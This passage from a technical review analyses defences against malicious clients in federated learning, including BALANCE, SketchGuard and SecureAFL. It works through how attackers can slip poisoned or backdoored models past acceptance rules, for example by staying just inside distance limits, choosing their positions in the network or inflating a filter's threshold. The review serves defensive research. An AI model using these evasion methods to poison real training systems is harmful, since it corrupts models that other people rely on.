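In an idealised example of such an attack, all honest clients have the same model, of length 10, and a fifth of the models each client accepts are malicious. Halfway through training, every malicious model can be 1.8 away from the honest model, in the same harmful direction, and still be accepted. With α = 0.5, this moves each honest model by 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.18 per round. The honest models move together, so the clients continue to accept one another's models. After 100 rounds, the honest models could have moved by 18, more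 than their original length. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a client taking one gradient step per round would need a gradient of length 600 to cancel the movement.

Rangwala and colleagues tested attacks of this kind while evaluating SketchGuard, their system for reducing the communication that BALANCE requires. In SketchGuard, clients first exchange short summaries of their models. They then download full models only from neighbours whose summaries pass a first check, and check those models again using BALANCE's rule. The tests trained 50 clients, 30% of them malicious, on images of handwritten letters and digits, and placed the malicious models at chosen distances from honest ones.

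With γ = 2, malicious models just outside BALANCE's limit had no visible effect, and the average honest client's error rate was 0.29. Malicious models just inside the limit raised it to 0.90. Lowering γ reduced that error rate to 0.57 at γ = 1 and 0.34 at γ = 0.5.

Rangwala and colleagues call γ = 2 BALANCE's published default, but the BALANCE paper gives 0.3, a value they didn't test. With γ = 2 and κ = 1, a client would accept an all-zero model for the first 69% of training. The 0.90 result therefore overstates the weakness of BALANCE as Fang and colleagues used it. But most of Rangwala's tests lasted only 35 rounds, whereas Fang's MNIST runs lasted 2,000, which gave small movements much longer to add up.

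*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an averaging rule as robust if its error is at most a fixed multiple of the differences between the honest models. When all the honest models are identical, such a rule must return exactly that model. BALANCE does not meet this definition, because its limit depends on the length of the client's model and not on how much the honest models differ. Even if all honest neighbours agree, it accepts a malicious model up to γ·exp(−κt/T)·‖w_i‖ away from the client's own.

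The Dissensus attack exploits differences between honest clients in another way. It comes from the same work as self-centered clipping and aims to stop honest clients from agreeing. The attacker sends each client models that counteract the pull of its honest neighbours. Suppose a client has a one-parameter model with the value 10, eight honest neighbours at 10.1 and two malicious ones. If both malicious neighbours send 9.6, the neighbours' average is exactly 10 and the client learns nothing from them. If the attack worked perfectly on every client, each would in effect train alone. All the values in this example are well within BALANCE's limit, even at the end of training. Fang and colleagues included Dissensus among their nine attacks, but the acceptance rule does not prevent this cancellation.

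Some attackers would be satisfied with that outcome. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023), which Fang co-wrote with Jia and Gong, introduced SelfishAttack. The malicious clients in the BALANCE paper only want to damage other clients' models, but selfish clients also want accurate models for themselves, to gain an advantage over the rest. They don't need to make the honest clients' models useless. On MNIST, keeping honest clients near the 0.29 error rate they get by training alone would be enough if the selfish clients could still reach 0.10.

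### Where the attackers are in the graph

The damage also depends on which clients are malicious. On a ring of 20 clients with four attackers, the honest clients remain connected only if the attackers are all next to each other. If the attackers are spread out, they divide the honest clients into four groups with no honest path between them. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) proves an upper limit on how many attackers decentralized algorithms can tolerate.

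Fang and colleagues used fixed positions for the malicious clients. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, let the attacker choose them. Their method estimates how much influence a set of clients will have on all the others over the whole of training, including influence passed on through honest clients. It builds the set one client at a time, then swaps clients in and out as long as this increases the estimate.

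Gabrielli and Tolomei tested BALANCE against a backdoor attack on MNIST, using two of the graphs from the original paper, with four of 20 clients malicious. Moving the attackers from their original positions to the chosen ones raised the average attack success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random graph and from 16.0% to 82.4% on the ring. In some cases, the backdoor succeeded more often under BALANCE than under plain averaging. They suggest that filtering can give more weight to malicious models that pass. This is plausible for a backdoor, since the attackers otherwise train normally and their models can stay close to honest ones.

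However, their version of BALANCE was much more permissive. They used γ = 1.5 and κ = 0.5, so the limit at the end of training was 0.91 times the length of the client's model, about eight times the limit with Fang's settings. Each client also gave its neighbours' models a total weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The results show that the attackers' positions can decide whether an attack succeeds, but not how well BALANCE would do with its original settings.

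Peng and colleagues found that the graph can make a robust rule worse than plain weighted averaging. They trained ten clients on MNIST, each with images of a single digit, and gave one of them false labels. On a fan-shaped graph, weighted averaging was more accurate than all five robust rules they tested, including a form of clipping. They show that this can happen when clients' data differ enough and either some honest clients have a larger share of malicious neighbours than the network as a whole, or the honest clients are disconnected. Their analysis covers only false labels, which limit how harmful a malicious model can be, and they did not test BALANCE.

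## SecureAFL, 2026: asynchronous defence without trusted data

Gao and colleagues, with Fang as last author, presented SecureAFL at the security conference ASIA CCS in June 2026. The paper calls the need for trusted data closely matching the clients' own "often unrealistic", whereas in 2022 Fang and colleagues had called a small trusted dataset affordable. SecureAFL's server has no clean data. It uses a record of each client's past updates to estimate what the absent clients would send now, which gives it a batch to compare without waiting for the clients to send one.

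### The case against trusted data

*AsyncFilter* (Kang and Li, 2024) had already raised the privacy objection to trusted data and added that collecting them could discourage clients from taking part. Gao and Fang object that trusted data must closely match clients' data. For AFLGuard, this is only partly right. When all 100 trusted examples came from one class, its error rate under the adaptive attack rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.32 to 0.39 on CIFAR-10, although the increases on HAR and the colorectal images were much larger. But these tests varied only the mix of classes, and trusted data can differ from clients' data in other ways. The objection applies more clearly to the choice of λ, for which the experiments used 200 representative examples.

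The SecureAFL experiments don't test the objection directly, because AFLGuard received 100 clean examples drawn at random from all the clients' data. Gao and colleagues found that AFLGuard's error rate rose sharply as each client's data became more concentrated in one class, and attributed this to a growing mismatch with the trusted data. But the trusted examples still represented the clients' combined data. The differences between individual clients grew, and no single dataset can match all of them. AFLGuard probably struggled in these tests because it uses one reference for every client.

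### Filtering updates by their history

The attacker again has full knowledge, and the server doesn't know how many clients are malicious. When an update arrives, the server first calculates its Lipschitz factor:

Lipschitz factor = ‖g_new − g_old‖ / ‖θ_new − θ_old‖

Here g_new is the new update, g_old is the same client's previous one, and θ_new and θ_old are the versions of the model on which the client computed them. Kardam uses a similar ratio. SecureAFL accepts the update if its factor is no higher than the 80th percentile of all factors recorded so far across all clients.

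Delay does not distort this factor, which depends only on the model versions the client worked on. In the earlier one-parameter example, where the gradient equals θ, a client that sent 3 at θ = 3 and then 2 at θ = 2 has a factor of 1, even if the server's model has since moved to 0.5. AFLGuard rejected that second update.

Now suppose that a model has two parameters, that a client's two versions were (2.0, 1.0) and (1.9, 1.1), and that the 80th percentile is 1.2. The model has moved by 0.14, which gives the following results:

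| Client's behaviour | Previous update | New update | Lipschitz factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | (1.0, −0.5) | (0.9, −0.4) | 1.0 | Accepted |
| **Sudden attack** | (1.0, −0.5) | (−50, 40) | 460 | Rejected |
| **Reverses every gradient** | (−1.0, 0.5) | (−0.9, 0.4) | 1.0 | Accepted |
| **Repeats one false update** | (−50, 40) | (−50, 40) | 0 | Accepted |

The filter detects abrupt changes, so a client that has been malicious from the start can pass by behaving consistently. Attackers can also raise the threshold, because the server records the factors of rejected updates too. If more than a fifth of all updates have very large factors, the 80th percentile is very large too, and nearly every update passes. Even without attackers, the filter rejects about a fifth of updates if the factors stay stable over time.

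A client's first update has no predecessor to compare it with. The published algorithm handles this only for the first update of the whole training run, by limiting that update's norm to 50.

### Estimating the absent clients' updates

The server next estimates a current update for each of the other clients:

estimate = g_last + H·(θ_now − θ_last)

where g_last is the last update the client sent, θ_last is the model it used, and H describes how its gradient changes as the model moves. In the one-parameter example, H is 1. If a client last sent 2 at θ = 2 and the model is now at 0.5, the estimate is 2 + (0.5 − 2) = 0.5, exactly the gradient that the client would compute now. The estimates therefore correct for delay, but the update that has just arrived gets no such correction.

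For a network with 140,000 parameters, H would have almost 20 billion entries. Instead of computing it, the server uses L-BFGS, a standard method that infers curvature from a few recent changes in the model and the gradient (three in the experiments). As the paper defines them, these gradient changes come from the server's own earlier estimates, so errors can carry over from one estimate to the next.

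Gao and colleagues measured the accuracy of the estimates on Fashion-MNIST. The average error was 81% of the true update's length in rounds 200 to 300, and 59% after round 700. Guessing zero would give an error of 100%. The estimates are rough, but they usually point in broadly the right direction.

### Taking the median

Finally, the server takes the coordinate-wise median and uses it to change the model:

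g = median(received update, estimates for the other n − 1 clients)

If the received update fails the filter, the server takes the median of the estimates alone. With 50 clients, at least 49 of the 50 vectors are estimates, so a new update has most of its influence later, through the estimates based on it.

As long as the consistent attackers that pass the filter are a minority, the median also limits how far they can move the result. Flooding should be less effective than against AFLGuard, because each client contributes only one vector to the median, however often it reports. But a flood of updates with high Lipschitz factors could still loosen the filter.

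Gao and colleagues removed components to test what each contributes. The table gives error rates on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of clients malicious. The Min-Max attack keeps malicious updates no further from honest ones than honest ones are from each other.

| Version | No attack | Min-Max | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full SecureAFL** | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| **Mean instead of median** | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
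| **Filter without estimates** | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| **Estimates and median without filter** | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Estimates only, ignoring new updates** | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The filter's large effect is puzzling. According to the paper, each estimate starts from the last update the client sent, whether or not the server accepted it. A rejected update would then return in the next round as the basis of an estimate, so the filter would remove only one vector in 50 from the median calculation. This could hardly lower the error rate from 0.90 to 0.18. Perhaps the code also keeps rejected updates out of the history, which might explain the effect.

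### What the server has to remember

For each client, the server must store the last update, the model version it belongs to and the three recent changes that L-BFGS needs. Storage and computing time per update therefore grow with the number of clients multiplied by the number of parameters. On Fashion-MNIST, the server used 0.456 GB of memory. With 300 clients, SecureAFL took 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.04 for undefended training and 0.08 for AFLGuard.

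This overhead is small because the model had only 140,000 parameters. With 1,000 clients and 100 million parameters, the stored changes alone would take about 1.2 terabytes, at four bytes per number. SecureAFL therefore seems better suited to a few dozen hospitals or banks than to millions of phones. Phones would also report too rarely to have a useful history.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates let the server infer more about how each client's data shape its updates over time. SecureAFL avoids the privacy problem of collecting trusted data but creates another. They suggest limiting the leakage by clipping updates, adding noise or using secure aggregation. Secure aggregation would be hard to combine with SecureAFL because it normally reveals only the sum of many clients' updates to the server, and SecureAFL needs each client's own.

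### The convergence theorem

Gao and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that, unlike those for AFLGuard and BALANCE, allows clients' data to be non-IID. It also covers non-convex losses. If the learning rate η is at most 1/(4L), the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most

4[F(θ(0)) − F*]/(ηT) + 4E²

where

E² ≤ C(ζ² + ε² + σ² + L²η²τ²G²)

F is the average loss of the honest clients and F* is its lowest possible value. The error floor, 4E², depends on how much honest clients' gradients differ (ζ), the estimation error (ε), the noise in clients' gradients (σ) and the maximum delay (τ). G limits the typical size of the vectors that enter the median. Neither more training nor a smaller learning rate removes the first three terms.

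The theorem requires fewer than (n − 1)/2 malicious clients, or at most 24 out of 50. The proof also assumes, without showing it, that the median's squared error is at most a constant times the honest vectors' average squared error. A counting argument proves this. If b of n clients are malicious, at least n/2 − b honest values in each coordinate are at least as far from the true value as the median is. The constant can therefore be (n − b)/(n/2 − b), which is 2.7 for 10 malicious clients out of 50, 6 for 20 and 26 for 24.

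The estimation error is a bigger problem. C is at least 1, because if all honest vectors have the same error, the median has it too. With the measured error of 59%, the error floor is at least 4 × 0.59², or about 1.4 times the squared length of a typical client's gradient. The squared length of the clients' average gradient cannot exceed that of a typical client's gradient, so the bound provides no information. Even if all the other terms were zero, the relative error would have to fall below 50% for the bound to become useful. The measurements support the assumption that ε is bounded, as Gao and colleagues claim, but the bound they imply is too large to guarantee anything.

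### Results against AFLGuard

Gao and colleagues compared SecureAFL with seven other asynchronous methods: undefended training, Kardam, BASGD, Zeno++, AFLGuard, Sageflow (which also uses trusted data) and AsyncDefender (which weights updates by their alignment with the shared model). They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) and Udacity's driving data, from which the model predicts steering angles. The first three datasets had 50 clients each and the other two had 10. In every case, 20% of clients were malicious and delays were up to 10.

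The ten attacks included five backdoor attacks and a sign flip, which reverses the gradient without lengthening it. The sign flip is a harder test for AFLGuard than the attack used in 2022, which reversed the gradient and made it ten times longer. The next table gives root mean squared errors for Udacity and error rates for the other datasets. The last column gives the success rate of the most successful backdoor attack.

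| | No attack | Sign flip | Gaussian | Min-Max | Adaptive | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fashion-MNIST, AFLGuard** | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| **Fashion-MNIST, SecureAFL** | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| **CIFAR-10, AFLGuard** | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| **CIFAR-10, SecureAFL** | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| **CIFAR-100, AFLGuard** | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
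| **CIFAR-100, SecureAFL** | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| **Tiny-ImageNet, AFLGuard** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| **Tiny-ImageNet, SecureAFL** | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| **Udacity, AFLGuard** | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.26 | – |
| **Udacity, SecureAFL** | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | – |

SecureAFL does better in every column, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100. But the two are almost equal under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, where Zeno++ does slightly better than both, at 0.32. The adaptive results for Tiny-ImageNet are not informative, because undefended training had an error rate of 0.60 under this attack and 0.61 without it. At least one figure also looks like a misprint, because Zeno++ has an error rate of 0.48 on CIFAR-100 without an attack but 0.21 under one of the backdoor attacks.

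The highest malicious share tested was 40%, on Fashion-MNIST, where SecureAFL still had the lowest error rates of the methods compared. The adaptive attacker knows that the server uses SecureAFL and tries to push the combined update as far as possible from what it would be without an attack. The paper doesn't describe any attempt to loosen the filter's threshold over time. The server also picked the reporting clients at random, so malicious clients could not flood it with updates.

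### AFLGuard in later tests

AFLGuard did much worse in some of these tests than in the original ones. The 2022 figures below are from tests with representative trusted data, to match the 2026 conditions. The backdoor column gives the success rate of the attack that scales up malicious updates.

| | No attack | Gaussian | Adaptive | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fashion-MNIST, 2022** | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
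| **Fashion-MNIST, 2026** | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| **CIFAR-10, 2022** | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| **CIFAR-10, 2026** | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

One likely reason is the learning rate. The 2026 tests used 0.01, which is 32 times the rate in the original tests on these datasets. Delays matter more at a higher rate, which would also explain why Gao and colleagues found AFLGuard sensitive to client delays and Fang and colleagues did not.

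The choice of λ may also matter, but SecureAFL doesn't give its value or describe how the experimenters chose it. The paper also describes AFLGuard as accepting any update that "aligns positively" with the server's, which is Zeno++'s test. Under that rule, about half the random updates in the Gaussian attack would pass at full length and probably ruin the model. AFLGuard withstood that attack, so the experimenters probably used the correct rule and described it loosely.

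Fang co-wrote both papers, so these tests are not independent. Two other groups have proposed rival defences, but their results don't establish how well AFLGuard works. Kang and Li compared AsyncFilter with an undefended system and with a defence designed for synchronous FL, but not with AFLGuard. AsyncFilter waits for updates from 40 of 100 clients, groups them by delay and discards those furthest from their group's running average. On CINIC-10, an extended version of CIFAR-10, it lowered the error rate under a gradient-reversal attack from 0.90 to 0.51 when 20% of clients were malicious.

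In *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a reference model on public data, which avoids collecting private examples. Their defence, Belisa, uses this model to compare how clients' models represent data internally. Across six datasets and five attacks, Belisa's average error rate was 0.42 times that of the methods they compared it with, but this average does not show how it compares with AFLGuard alone. They also argue that the consistency of updates over time is an unreliable test because clients' data and devices differ, an objection that also applies to SecureAFL's filter.
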